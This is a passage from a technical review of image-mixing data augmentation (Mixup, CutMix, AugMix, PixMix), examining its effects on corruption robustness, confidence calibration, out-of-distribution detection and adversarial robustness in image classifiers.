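However, the link to corruption is only a correlation. The autoencoders trained without labels, so they measure what the mixed images contain rather than what a classifier uses. Harris and colleagues checked real classifiers with Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions that contribute most to a prediction. The total marked activity was 146 for ordinary training, 162 for Mixup and 131 for CutMix. The differences were consistent across five runs, but a larger total could have several causes.

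FMix's results on corrupted images also count against this explanation. By Harris and colleagues' measure, FMix preserves the original data even better than CutMix, so if the explanation were right, FMix should do at least as badly on these images. But it did better than CutMix in the *S²-FracMix* comparison.

### Flat minima

The loss around a network's trained weights can be flat, so that small changes to the weights barely raise it, or sharp. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* argues that augmentation improves robustness by leading to flatter minima. The argument has three steps:

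1. To a first approximation, a small change to an image has the same effect on the output as some small change to the weights.
2. If the loss is zero for every image within some radius of each training image, it therefore also stays zero for every set of weights within a related radius.
3. A flatter minimum gives a lower upper bound on the error on new data.

The main condition is that the augmentation can produce every image within some radius of the original, which AugMix doesn't strictly meet. With three chains of up to three operations, an AugMix image depends on at most 12 continuous random numbers (nine operation strengths, two free chain weights and m, the weight for mixing with the original), while a CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. AugMix can therefore produce some of the images close to the original, but not all of them.

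The bound is also too general to explain differences between corruptions. It includes a term for how different the training and test distributions are, and this term is the same for every augmentation. If clean and corrupted images are easy to tell apart, this term alone approaches 1, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway.

The experiments measured how close augmented images stay to the originals, how flat the minima are and how many mistakes the networks make. The table gives results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. The loss column shows the average loss after small random changes to the weights, so a lower value means a flatter minimum. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations, and StyleAug changes an image's style.

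| Training | Images within a distance of 0.5 (%) | Loss near the trained weights | Error on CIFAR-100-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 2.37 | 59.1 |
| AugMix | 9.9 | 1.87 | 42.6 |
| RandAugment | 3.8 | 1.67 | 46.6 |
| PixMix | 0.1 | 1.40 | 35.1 |
| DeepAugment | 0.0 | 2.38 | 62.3 |
| StyleAug | 0.0 | 3.39 | 70.9 |

Methods that produced some images near the original had flatter minima and lower error than ordinary training. But the paper's results contradict its further claim that denser coverage brings larger gains. PixMix produced far fewer nearby images than AugMix, yet its error was 7.5 points lower. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment covered the area near the original almost equally, but error under corruption was 69.3% with AugMix and 56.7% with DeepAugment, compared with 69.4% for ordinary training.

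Flatness tracks error somewhat better than closeness does, but this depends on how flatness is measured. By one of the paper's three measures, DeepAugment had by far the flattest minimum on CIFAR-100, yet its error under corruption was higher than that of ordinary training. These results are correlational because augmentation changes both the images and the flatness. A causal test would flatten the minimum without changing the images, for example with sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer designed to find flat minima. The theory also excludes methods that change labels, so it cannot explain the difference between Mixup and CutMix.

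### Contrast, fog and pixelation

If a method helps more with some types of corruption than others, the pattern can help distinguish between the explanations. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pattern for Mixup combined with distillation, in which a small student network learns to imitate the output probabilities of a large teacher. The teachers were trained without Mixup, and the students learned from the teachers' outputs on blended images.

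The table shows how many percentage points more accurate a student of ConvNeXt-Large, a large convolutional network, was than a baseline student on CIFAR-100-C. On clean images, it was 5.2 points more accurate.

| Corruption | Average gain over five severities | Gain at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | +19.1 | +39.0 |
| Motion blur | +11.0 | +13.3 |
| Fog | +10.9 | +18.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +6.8 | +3.2 |
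| JPEG compression | +4.2 | +3.5 |
| Pixelation | +1.5 | −1.4 |

Medina and colleagues explain the pattern by the smoothness of blends, which prepares the student for similarly smooth changes such as fog and reduced contrast, but not for noise or pixelation. This is plausible for contrast, because every Mixup image contains a faded copy of each source image. It fits the motion blur results less well, because the average gain there was as large as for fog.

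They also describe blends as low-frequency images that make the student depend on broad spatial structure. This explanation conflicts with Yin and colleagues' experiments, where making a network rely on low frequencies helped with pixelation but hurt on fog and contrast. The distilled students showed nearly the opposite pattern, so they did not simply learn to prefer low frequencies.

The study doesn't show that Mixup causes the pattern, however, because it describes the baseline student as trained with Mixup in one place and without it in another. The gains come from adding a teacher if the baseline used Mixup, and from adding both a teacher and Mixup if it didn't. The pixelation results may also contain an error, since the students of two teachers have identical accuracies at four of the five severities.

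In Chun and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, which used no teacher model, Mixup helped about equally on all four groups of corruptions. Mixup's blended images resemble faded ones, which could explain the gains on fog and contrast, but it doesn't explain a similar gain on noise.

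## Does mixing make a model's confidence more trustworthy?

Image mixing usually makes confidence more trustworthy on corrupted images, but strong mixing can make it much less trustworthy on clean ones. Mixup and CutMix train on mixed labels, which lower a network's confidence. This helps an overconfident network but harms one that was already well calibrated. AugMix and PixMix keep one-hot labels, and on average they improved calibration on both clean and corrupted images. Better calibration doesn't guarantee better detection of unfamiliar inputs. In several tests, Mixup improved calibration but worsened detection.

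### Why mixed labels lower confidence

With Mixup at α = 1, the larger share of the label averages 0.75, compared with 1 in ordinary training. Only a tenth of the blends contain less than 5% of a second image, so the network is rarely trained to be nearly certain. It could still learn to be certain about unmixed images, since an image with nothing blended in keeps its one-hot label. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024), a study of the last layer of Mixup networks, describes the mixing weight λ as a gauge of the network's confidence.

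Whether lowering a network's confidence improves calibration depends on how overconfident the network already is. In an invented example, a network trained without mixing is right on 95% of clean images with an average confidence of 98%, and on 73% of corrupted images with an average confidence of 93%. It is overconfident by 3 points on clean images and by 20 on corrupted ones. Suppose mixing lowers its confidence by 15 points everywhere and leaves its accuracy unchanged. The network is then underconfident by 12 points on clean images and overconfident by 5 on corrupted ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it would rise on clean images and could fall sharply on corrupted ones.

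### Mild mixing on clean images

*On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019) was the first detailed study of Mixup's effect on calibration. When a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100 without Mixup, its accuracy levelled off but its confidence kept rising. With Mixup, accuracy and confidence stayed much closer together. The table gives the paper's results for a ResNet-18, in percent. Mild mixing means α = 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

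| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 2.3 | 78.3 | 4.9 |
| Mixup, mild | 96.2 | 1.9 | 79.6 | 3.5 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0 | 10.0 | 79.5 | 9.1 |
| Label smoothing | 95.5 | 8.9 | 79.1 | 6.6 |

Mild mixing lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 points on CIFAR-100. With α = 1, the value used in the original Mixup experiments on CIFAR, the ECE was more than four times that of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and almost twice on CIFAR-100. Accuracy hardly differed between the two mixing strengths, so someone who tuned α for accuracy alone could easily miss the worse calibration.

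The best mixing strength depends on how calibration is measured. Thulasidasan and colleagues also computed an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It kept falling as α rose and the mixing got stronger, while the ECE was best for α between 0.2 and 0.4 and then got worse.

The improvement in calibration depends on mixing the labels as well as the images. When Thulasidasan and colleagues gave each blended image the one-hot label of its dominant image, the benefit disappeared. Blending hidden features, as Manifold Mixup does, was less reliable than blending pixels. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, an 18-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 22% with Manifold Mixup and 4.7% with Mixup. Training for 2,000 epochs reduced Manifold Mixup's ECE to 6%.

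### Why larger models gain more

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved that Mixup can improve calibration when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, and that it harms calibration when the model has far fewer. Their main model has two classes, whose examples form Gaussian clouds of width σ around the points θ* and −θ* in p dimensions. The classifier estimates θ* from n examples with labels of +1 or −1:

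θ̂ = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i

Its stated log-odds for the positive class, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability, are 2θ̂·x/σ².

The estimate contains noise in all p dimensions, which makes θ̂ too long. For large n and p, the stated log-odds are too large by a factor of about

1 + σ²p / (n‖θ*‖²)

so the classifier is overconfident, and more so when it has more parameters per example. Mixup multiplies θ̂ by about 1 − 2c, where c is the average of λ(1 − λ). With α = 1, c is 1/6 and the factor is 2/3. The table applies these formulas with σ and ‖θ*‖ both equal to 1, for an input whose correct probability is 0.73.

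| Parameters per training example | Stated without Mixup | Stated with Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

In the first row, the classifier was already calibrated, and Mixup makes it underconfident. In the second, Mixup happens to correct the error exactly, and in the third it corrects part of the error.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when they varied the depth of fully connected networks and their width, from 10 to 3,000 neurons per layer. Mixup with α = 1 lowered ECE in the larger networks and sometimes raised it in the small ones. But capacity doesn't reliably predict whether mixup lowers ECE in convolutional networks. Setting α = 1 raised the ECE of Thulasidasan and colleagues' ResNet-18, which has far more parameters than CIFAR-10 has images. The theorem guarantees only that some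 mixing strength helps, and the best α may be well below 1.

Another theorem covers test data whose class centres have moved to θ′ and −θ′. Mixup still lowers the ECE if

(θ′ − θ*)·θ* ≤ p/(2n)

Any shift that moves the two centres straight towards each other meets this condition. The classes become harder to tell apart, so an unchanged classifier becomes more overconfident and benefits more from having its confidence lowered.

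### Temperature scaling and ensembles

A network's confidence can also be corrected after training. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested in 2017, divides every raw score by one number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. For example, with two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.88 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2. Changing T does not change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. The user chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled images.

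Zhang and colleagues show that, in their Gaussian model, the right choice of T removes all calibration error with or without Mixup, because the classifier is off by a constant factor either way. Mixup therefore has no lasting advantage in that model if there are enough held-out data to choose T. They suggest that Mixup may be most useful for small datasets, where people recalibrate less often after training.

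Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, found that Mixup networks were usually less well calibrated than ordinary ones once both had been corrected after training. They attributed this to the part of Mixup that shrinks every label towards the average. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence using a single number, can correct confidence that is too low by a similar factor on every image, but it cannot restore differences between easy and hard images that training has blurred. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, note that temperature scaling can also change which method ranks best. Most comparisons of mixing methods report calibration without it, so they don't show which method is best for someone who will recalibrate.

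Temperature scaling has a weakness under corruption because the user normally chooses T on clean images. For an underconfident Mixup network, that T will be below 1, so it also raises confidence on corrupted images, where lower confidence may have been an advantage.

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which lowers confidence wherever the networks disagree. This helps when the networks are overconfident, but Mixup's soft labels also lower confidence. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found that the two together can leave the ensemble underconfident. Their correction adjusts mixing by class and turns it off for classes on which the model is already underconfident. Label smoothing can also harm calibration when combined with mixing. In Chun and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, it lowered the ECE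 of an ordinary network from 8.0% to 2.5% but raised that of a Mixup network from 7.9% to 15.2% and that of a CutMix network from 4.9% to 7.9%.

### The ranking reverses under corruption

The AugMix experiments show that Mixup can either improve or worsen calibration. The table gives the RMS calibration error in percent, averaged over the four networks that Hendrycks and colleagues trained with each method.

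| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 | 23.0 |
| Cutout | 4.7 | 22.5 |
| Mixup | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| CutMix | 4.2 | 19.6 |
| AutoAugment | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| AugMix | 3.6 | 8.5 |

Mixup had by far the highest error on clean images and the second lowest on corrupted ones. With all four networks, it did worse than ordinary training on clean images and better on corrupted ones. CutMix did better than ordinary training on both test sets, but its improvement on corrupted images was much smaller than Mixup's.

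Models trained with AugMix made fewer than half as many mistakes on CIFAR-10-C as models trained the ordinary way, so high confidence was more often justified. On ImageNet-C, their calibration error stayed almost steady as the corruptions became more severe, even though their classification error rose.

On CIFAR-100, where ordinary networks make more mistakes, Mixup also improved calibration on clean images. In the PixMix experiments, the RMS calibration error was 14.6% for ordinary training, 10.5% for Mixup and 7.0% for PixMix. On the corrupted images of CIFAR-100-C, the errors were 31.2%, 13.0% and 8.1%. AugMix without its consistency loss had a calibration error of 18.8% on CIFAR-100-C, higher than Mixup's, although it misclassified far fewer images (35.4% against 48.0%).

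PixMix's outside pictures matter more for calibration than for accuracy. Its calibration error on CIFAR-100-C was 15.5% with altered copies alone. Using only outside pictures brought this down to 6.0%, lower than the full method's error. Adding CutMix to PixMix also lowered the calibration error, from 8.1% to 6.0% on corrupted images and from 7.0% to 4.4% on clean ones. So some label mixing can help a network that already trains on varied images.

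### The puzzling ImageNet-R results

The ImageNet part of the PixMix study contains an exception to the pattern. The table gives the RMS calibration error of ResNet-50 in percent.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.6 | 12.0 | 20.7 | 19.7 |
| Mixup | 5.8 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 44.6 |
| CutMix | 6.2 | 9.1 | 15.3 | 43.5 |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 4.5 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 13.2 |
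| PixMix | 3.6 | 6.3 | 5.8 | 11.0 |

Mixup and CutMix improved calibration on both corrupted test sets, but on renditions their calibration error was more than twice that of ordinary training. Hendrycks and colleagues give no explanation. Lower accuracy cannot be the reason, because Mixup classified slightly more renditions correctly than ordinary training (37.7% against 36.2%).

If the Mixup network were overconfident by about 45 points, its average confidence on renditions would be around 82%. The same calculation gives about 56% for the ordinary network. It would be strange for a method that otherwise lowers confidence to raise it by 26 points on this test set.

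Underconfidence fits the method better, but the error is still oddly large. A network that is right on 37.7% of images cannot be underconfident by more than 37.7 points on average, so an RMS error of 44.6% would require the gaps to vary widely, with very low confidence even on images that the network nearly always gets right. Part of the error could come from how testers restrict predictions to ImageNet-R's 200 classes. If they compute the softmax over all 1,000 classes first and don't rescale it, the probability assigned to the other 800 is lost, and a network with soft predictions may lose more.

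The figures may also be wrong. The study's detailed results list identical errors for CutMix and ordinary training on all 15 types of ImageNet-C corruption but give them different mCEs, so at least one row appears to be a copying error. Each network's average confidence on ImageNet-R would show whether the calibration errors come from too much or too little confidence. Until someone repeats the measurement, these two numbers are weak evidence that image mixing harms calibration on renditions.

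### Strong mixing and the gradient penalty

Lower confidence stops helping on corrupted images when a network makes few mistakes on them. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with an 18-layer ResNet, NoisyMix, which blends features and adds noise, classified about 91.5% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly but had an ECE of 20.8%. Ordinary training had 75.5% accuracy and an ECE of 17.6%. Most of NoisyMix's ECE must come from underconfidence, because with 8.5% of images misclassified, overconfidence can account for at most 8.5 points, which leaves at least 12 points of underconfidence.

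Hu and colleagues' remedy, DRO-Augment, comes from distributionally robust optimization. This approach minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions within a distance ρ of the training data. Finding the worst distribution is difficult, so they approximate it with a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the input:

loss = average loss on mixed images + ρ · (average of ‖∇_x ℓ‖^q)^(1/q)

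With this penalty, NoisyMix's ECE on CIFAR-10-C fell to 7.8% and its accuracy rose by 0.25 points. On CIFAR-100-C, the ECE fell from 21.9% to 13.0% and accuracy changed by only 0.14 points. The penalty also lowered the ECE of Mixup and Manifold Mixup on both corrupted test sets. The accompanying theory bounds the loss on new data but doesn't explain why the penalty improves calibration.

Reducing the mixing strength may be a simpler solution. The table gives results, in percent, from a separate set of runs of NoisyMix without the penalty.

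| Mixing strength α | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.5 | 4.2 | 69.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | 91.3 | 9.3 | 70.2 | 11.9 |
| 0.6 | 90.8 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 91.5 | 21.2 | 71.3 | 21.7 |

On CIFAR-10-C, lowering α from 1 to 0.2 reduced the ECE by 17 points without lowering accuracy. This was a larger reduction than the penalty achieved at α = 1. On CIFAR-100-C, the same change in α lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The trade-off between robustness and calibration that Hu and colleagues describe is therefore clear only on CIFAR-100-C, the harder dataset.

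At α = 0.2, the penalty sometimes made calibration worse, raising ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 4.1% to 5.7% for NoisyMix and from 8.5% to 10.7% for Mixup. This would be expected if the penalty works mainly by raising confidence, which helps only an underconfident network.

All of these networks used a single random seed, so small differences mean little. Two NoisyMix runs with the same α and ρ had ECEs of 7.6% and 10.7% on CIFAR-10-C. The drop from about 21% is much larger than this 3.1-point gap, but many differences between neighbouring settings are not.

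### Other ways to repair the labels

RegMixup is one of several methods that address the soft labels more directly. It keeps the unmixed images in training, where near-certainty is correct, so the network can learn to be less confident only on images that look mixed. Pinto and colleagues reported that this usually gave better uncertainty estimates than Mixup under distribution shift.

Wang, Li and colleagues' own fix keeps one-hot labels throughout. Bouniot and colleagues describe it as making two sets of mixed samples and then working out the correct labels. If two blends contain the same dog and cat in different proportions, the network can combine its outputs to recover separate predictions for the dog and the cat. The loss then compares each prediction with its original label, so it no longer pushes the network towards lower confidence.

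RankMixup, by Noh, Park and colleagues (2023), uses the mixing coefficient only to rank images by how confident the network should be about them. It should be more confident about an original image than about a blend, and more confident about a blend that is 80% dog than about one that is 60% dog. Training penalises the wrong order but doesn't require confidences of exactly 0.8 and 0.6. This makes sense because an image that is 60% dog by pixel brightness need not have a 60% chance of being a dog.

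AutoLabel, by Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), softens the normally one-hot labels used with methods such as AugMix. A heavily distorted dog may be hard to recognise, so labelling it 100% dog can make the model overconfident. AutoLabel gives more distorted images softer labels and chooses how much softer based on the model's calibration on held-out images. The result depends on how well those held-out images represent the ones the model will be used on.

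Bouniot and colleagues adjust the distribution of λ for each pair, so that similar images mix strongly and dissimilar ones stay closer to their originals. They argue that a mixed label is more likely to be wrong when the two source images are far apart, because the blend may then resemble neither class. Any two images can still be paired, unlike with the nearest-neighbour pairing that removed most of Mixup's gain in 2017.

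These methods address different problems. RegMixup and the method of Wang, Li and colleagues address the lack of confident targets, while RankMixup, AutoLabel and the method of Bouniot and colleagues address labels that don't match the image. Ranking them fairly would require training them all in the same way and testing them on clean and corrupted images, before and after temperature scaling.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

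Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection depends on whether a model gives familiar images higher confidence than unfamiliar ones. Lowering every confidence score by the same amount would not affect detection. Detection gets worse if mixing lowers the scores of familiar images so much that they overlap with the scores of unfamiliar ones.

The two main comparisons of mixing methods give conflicting results for CutMix. Chun and colleagues report detection error, the share of inputs the detector puts on the wrong side of a confidence threshold, using the best threshold for each method. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%. The PixMix study reports AUROC, where higher is better. All figures are in percent.

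| Training | Detection error, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.05 | 77.7 | 91.9 | 79.7 |
| Cutout | 28.73 | 74.3 | 91.4 | 81.7 |
| Mixup | 39.09 | 71.7 | 88.2 | 72.2 |
| CutMix | 10.95 | 74.4 | 92.0 | 78.4 |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | – | 84.9 | 89.2 | 84.2 |
| PixMix | – | 89.3 | 97.0 | 85.7 |

Mixup had the worst result in every column. CutMix had the lowest detection error in Chun and colleagues' study, but in the PixMix study its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was lower than that of ordinary training.

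The detectors are unlikely to explain this, since both studies use the classifier's confidence as the score, following Hendrycks and Gimpel. The foreign images differ more. Five of Chun and colleagues' seven sources are cropped or resized photographs of objects and scenes, and the other two are random noise. The PixMix study uses computer-generated blobs, textures, house numbers, two kinds of noise and two sets of scene photographs. Neither study breaks down CutMix's result by source, so it is unclear whether the choice of images is the cause.

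The training recipe matters at least as much. When Chun and colleagues added ShakeDrop's random disturbances to training, CutMix's detection error rose from 10.95% to 19.82%. ShakeDrop without CutMix gave 19.76%, so CutMix no longer had an advantage. Mixup's error fell from 39.09% to 22.92% with ShakeDrop. The PixMix study used a different network, trained for 100 epochs instead of 300. CutMix's strong result therefore seems to depend on one particular recipe, while Mixup was worse than ordinary training in both studies.

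Mixup did better in Thulasidasan and colleagues' test, which used a VGG-16 trained on the ten classes of STL-10 and a mild α of 0.4. The AUROC rose from 80.6% to 83.3% on ImageNet classes absent from training, and from 73.3% to 95.9% on random noise. Temperature scaling reduced the AUROC to 56.2% and 54.2%, respectively. The drop is surprisingly large because dividing the scores by a constant changes the order of images' confidences only indirectly, and with two classes it could not change the order at all.

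Pinto and colleagues found that Mixup networks make uncertain predictions on both familiar and foreign images, which leaves little difference for a detector to use. They offer this as an explanation for Mixup's failures at detection. RegMixup improved detection in most of their tests. The explanation also accounts for how Mixup can improve calibration but worsen detection in the same experiment. On CIFAR-100, Mixup cut calibration error under corruption from 31.2% to 13.0% but lowered the detection AUROC from 77.7% to 71.7%.

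PixMix improved both. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 almost matched Outlier Exposure's 90.3%, even though Outlier Exposure explicitly trains the classifier to be uncertain about foreign images. Hendrycks and colleagues found this surprising because PixMix trains on strange textures with ordinary one-hot labels, which one might expect to make the classifier more confident on strange inputs.

How much PixMix helps depends heavily on the kind of foreign input. In a separate test with a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a set of scene photographs, PixMix raised the average AUROC from 64.2% to 87.6%. About 84% of that gain came from two kinds of noise and the computer-generated blobs, all of which the model detected perfectly. The AUROC rose from 66.6% to 80.3% on textures and from 63.0% to 71.5% on ImageNet photographs. On photographs of 69 kinds of scene missing from training, the inputs most like the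 training images, it rose only from 61.5% to 62.3%.

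## Does mixing protect against adversarial examples?

Mixing alone gives almost no protection against a strong attack. Networks trained with Mixup or CutMix can look much more robust in tests with a weak attack, but they still misclassify nearly every image when the attack takes several small steps. Mixing is more useful inside adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. It can recover much of the accuracy on unaltered images that a network loses through adversarial training.

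### One-step and iterated attacks

An attacker makes an adversarial example by searching for a small change to an image that causes a particular network to misclassify it. Each pixel value can usually change by at most a fixed budget, ε. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255 can become anything from 92 to 108, a change people hardly notice.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes how the loss changes with each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

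x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x ℓ(f(x), y))

Tiny changes add up because an image has so many pixels. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so if changing each one by 8/255 raises a class score by 0.003, changing them all raises it by about 9.2.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + s · sign(∇_x ℓ(f(x_t), y)))

Here s is the step size, and Π moves any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps.

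Both are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the images with a different network and hopes they also fool the target.

Adversarial training is a min-max problem, like AugMax's search for hard mixtures, but the search covers changes to every pixel:

min_θ E[max_δ ℓ(f(x + δ), y)], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

In practice, each training step runs a short PGD attack and trains the network to give the attacked images their original labels.

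### Mixup and CutMix under attack

In the original Mixup study, Zhang and colleagues attacked ResNet-101 networks trained on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives errors in percent.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| One step, white-box | 90.7 | 75.2 |
| Ten steps, white-box | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| One step, transferred | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| Ten steps, transferred | 57.3 | 40.9 |

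The original Mixup paper describes its network as 2.7 times more robust to the one-step white-box attack than an ordinarily trained network, based on accuracies of 24.8% and 9.3% respectively. A ten-step attack removed nearly all of this advantage. Mixup helped more against adversarial images transferred from another network. However, that network was ordinarily trained, so its images may have been more effective against the other ordinary network than against the Mixup network. An attacker could instead train a Mixup network to make the images.

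Chun and colleagues used only the one-step attack, with a budget of 8/255. The table again gives errors in percent.

| Training | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, PyramidNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.85 | 84.20 |
| Label smoothing | 73.60 | 82.82 |
| Cutout | 88.50 | 91.07 |
| Mixup | 75.60 | 63.85 |
| CutMix | 69.04 | 88.88 |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 67.41 | 74.00 |

CutMix had the lowest error of the single methods on ImageNet but did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-100. Label smoothing, which doesn't change the images, lowered the error on ImageNet slightly more than Mixup did. Part of the gain from mixing may therefore come from the softer labels.

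Mixup's gains against one-step attacks disappear under iterated attacks. In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) ran both kinds of attack on the same CIFAR-10 networks, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Mixup cut the error under the one-step attack from 56.9% to 32.6%, below the 41.9% with adversarial training. Under PGD-20, the iterated attack, the error was 99.3% with Mixup and 54.9% with adversarial training.

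In the PixMix study, Hendrycks and colleagues used PGD-20 with a budget of only 2/255. All figures are errors in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Cutout | 96.0 | 98.5 |
| Mixup | 93.3 | 97.4 |
| CutMix | 92.1 | 97.0 |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 86.8 | 95.6 |
| PixMix | 82.1 | 92.9 |

Mixup and CutMix did slightly worse than ordinary training on both datasets. (Another table in the paper gives a 96.5% error rate for ordinary training on CIFAR-100, which doesn't change the ranking.) PixMix did best but got only 7% of the attacked CIFAR-100 images right. On ImageNet, every method's accuracy fell to zero.

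### Why weak attacks mislead

FGSM follows the slope of the loss at the clean image, on the assumption that the loss keeps rising in that direction. Suppose the loss along that direction is 0.1 at the clean image, 2.5 halfway through the attack budget and 0.4 at the end. FGSM tests only the image at the end, where the loss is 0.4, while PGD can find the peak. The network therefore looks robust to FGSM even though a harmful image lies closer to the original.

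Some training methods make the gradient flat or noisy near the images without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. Lamb and colleagues describe three warning signs:

- A transfer attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker has more information.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy down to zero.
- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.

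Passing these checks doesn't prove that a defence works. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all 13 published defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Nearly all the original studies had used attacks adapted to the defence, but many had reused an attack that worked on an older defence without redesigning it for the new one.

### What the theory guarantees

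Zhang, Deng and colleagues used their second-order expansion of the Mixup loss to prove a link with adversarial robustness. They compared it with the adversarial loss, which is the average loss after the worst permitted change to each training image, also expanded to second order. Their theorem for neural networks covers two classes and the logistic loss, and makes three assumptions:

- The network puts every training image on the correct side of its decision boundary.
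- Its score satisfies f(x) = ∇f(x)·x and has no curvature at the training images, as in a ReLU network without bias terms.
- Every image, treated as a vector of pixel values, has at least some minimum length c.

The approximate Mixup loss is then at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss for changes to image x_i of Euclidean length up to

η_i = E[a] · |cos(∇f(x_i), x_i)| · c

As before, a is the fraction of the way that Mixup moves an image towards another, and the cosine measures how closely the gradient lines up with the image. Lowering the Mixup loss therefore also lowers an upper limit on this adversarial loss.

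The main step compares R₁, the first term of the expansion, with the effect of an attack. If the average image is zero, R₁ contributes E[a] · |p_i − y_i| · |f(x_i)| for each image. Under the second assumption, |f(x_i)| is the gradient's length times the image's length times the cosine. To first order, an attack of length η raises the loss by η · |p_i − y_i| times the gradient's length. The two expressions are equal when η is E[a] times the image's length times the cosine. Replacing the image's length with the minimum c gives η_i.

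A model can satisfy this bound and still fail completely under PGD, partly because η_i can be very small. For a linear classifier, the image's length times the cosine equals the image's distance from the decision boundary. The theorem therefore covers changes of at most E[a] times that distance, where E[a] is a third for α = 1 and a seventh for α = 0.2. Changes this small can't make the classifier get a training image wrong, but an attacker can make larger ones.

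The cosine also limits what the theorem covers in a neural network. If centred pixel values have a typical size of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, then with α = 1 the theorem covers perturbations of size 8/255 only if the cosine is at least 0.38. In an experiment with 100 artificial data points, the smallest cosine after training was 0.06, although several points had values above 0.8.

The expansion also relies on the slope at the clean image, as FGSM does, but PGD keeps searching where that approximation no longer holds. Zhang, Deng and colleagues limit their conclusion to small attacks, which they say tend to be single-step.

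Park and colleagues extended the bound to CutMix and other mask-based methods. But an upper bound on CutMix's adversarial loss doesn't show that the loss is lower than with ordinary training. In Chun and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, CutMix had a higher error than ordinary training, even under FGSM.

### Interpolated Adversarial Training

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on clean images. Lamb and colleagues tried to reduce this cost by adding Mixup. Each step of their method works as follows:

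1. Blend the clean images and their labels, and compute the loss.
2. Attack the clean images with seven steps of PGD.
3. Blend the attacked images with each other, mix their original labels in the same proportions, and compute a second loss.
4. Average the two losses and update the weights.

The table gives error rates in percent for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255. Adversarial training used both clean and attacked images.

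| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.43 | 56.92 | 99.83 | 100.00 |
| Adversarial training | 12.32 | 41.87 | 50.97 | 54.87 |
| Interpolated, with Mixup | 6.45 | 33.83 | 49.88 | 54.89 |

Adding Mixup removed about three quarters of the extra clean error and left the PGD-20 error unchanged. On house numbers (SVHN), however, the same type of network was less robust with Mixup, with a PGD-20 error of 58.4% compared with 53.5% for plain adversarial training. A version with Manifold Mixup had a slightly lower error than both, at 52.8%.

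For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, the Mixup version had lower error than adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 1/255 (17.9% against 21.4%) but higher error at 10/255 (78.5% against 74.7%). Its error rose by only about half a percentage point when the attack went from 20 to 1,000 steps, and transfer attacks were weaker than white-box ones, so its robustness is unlikely to come from gradient masking.

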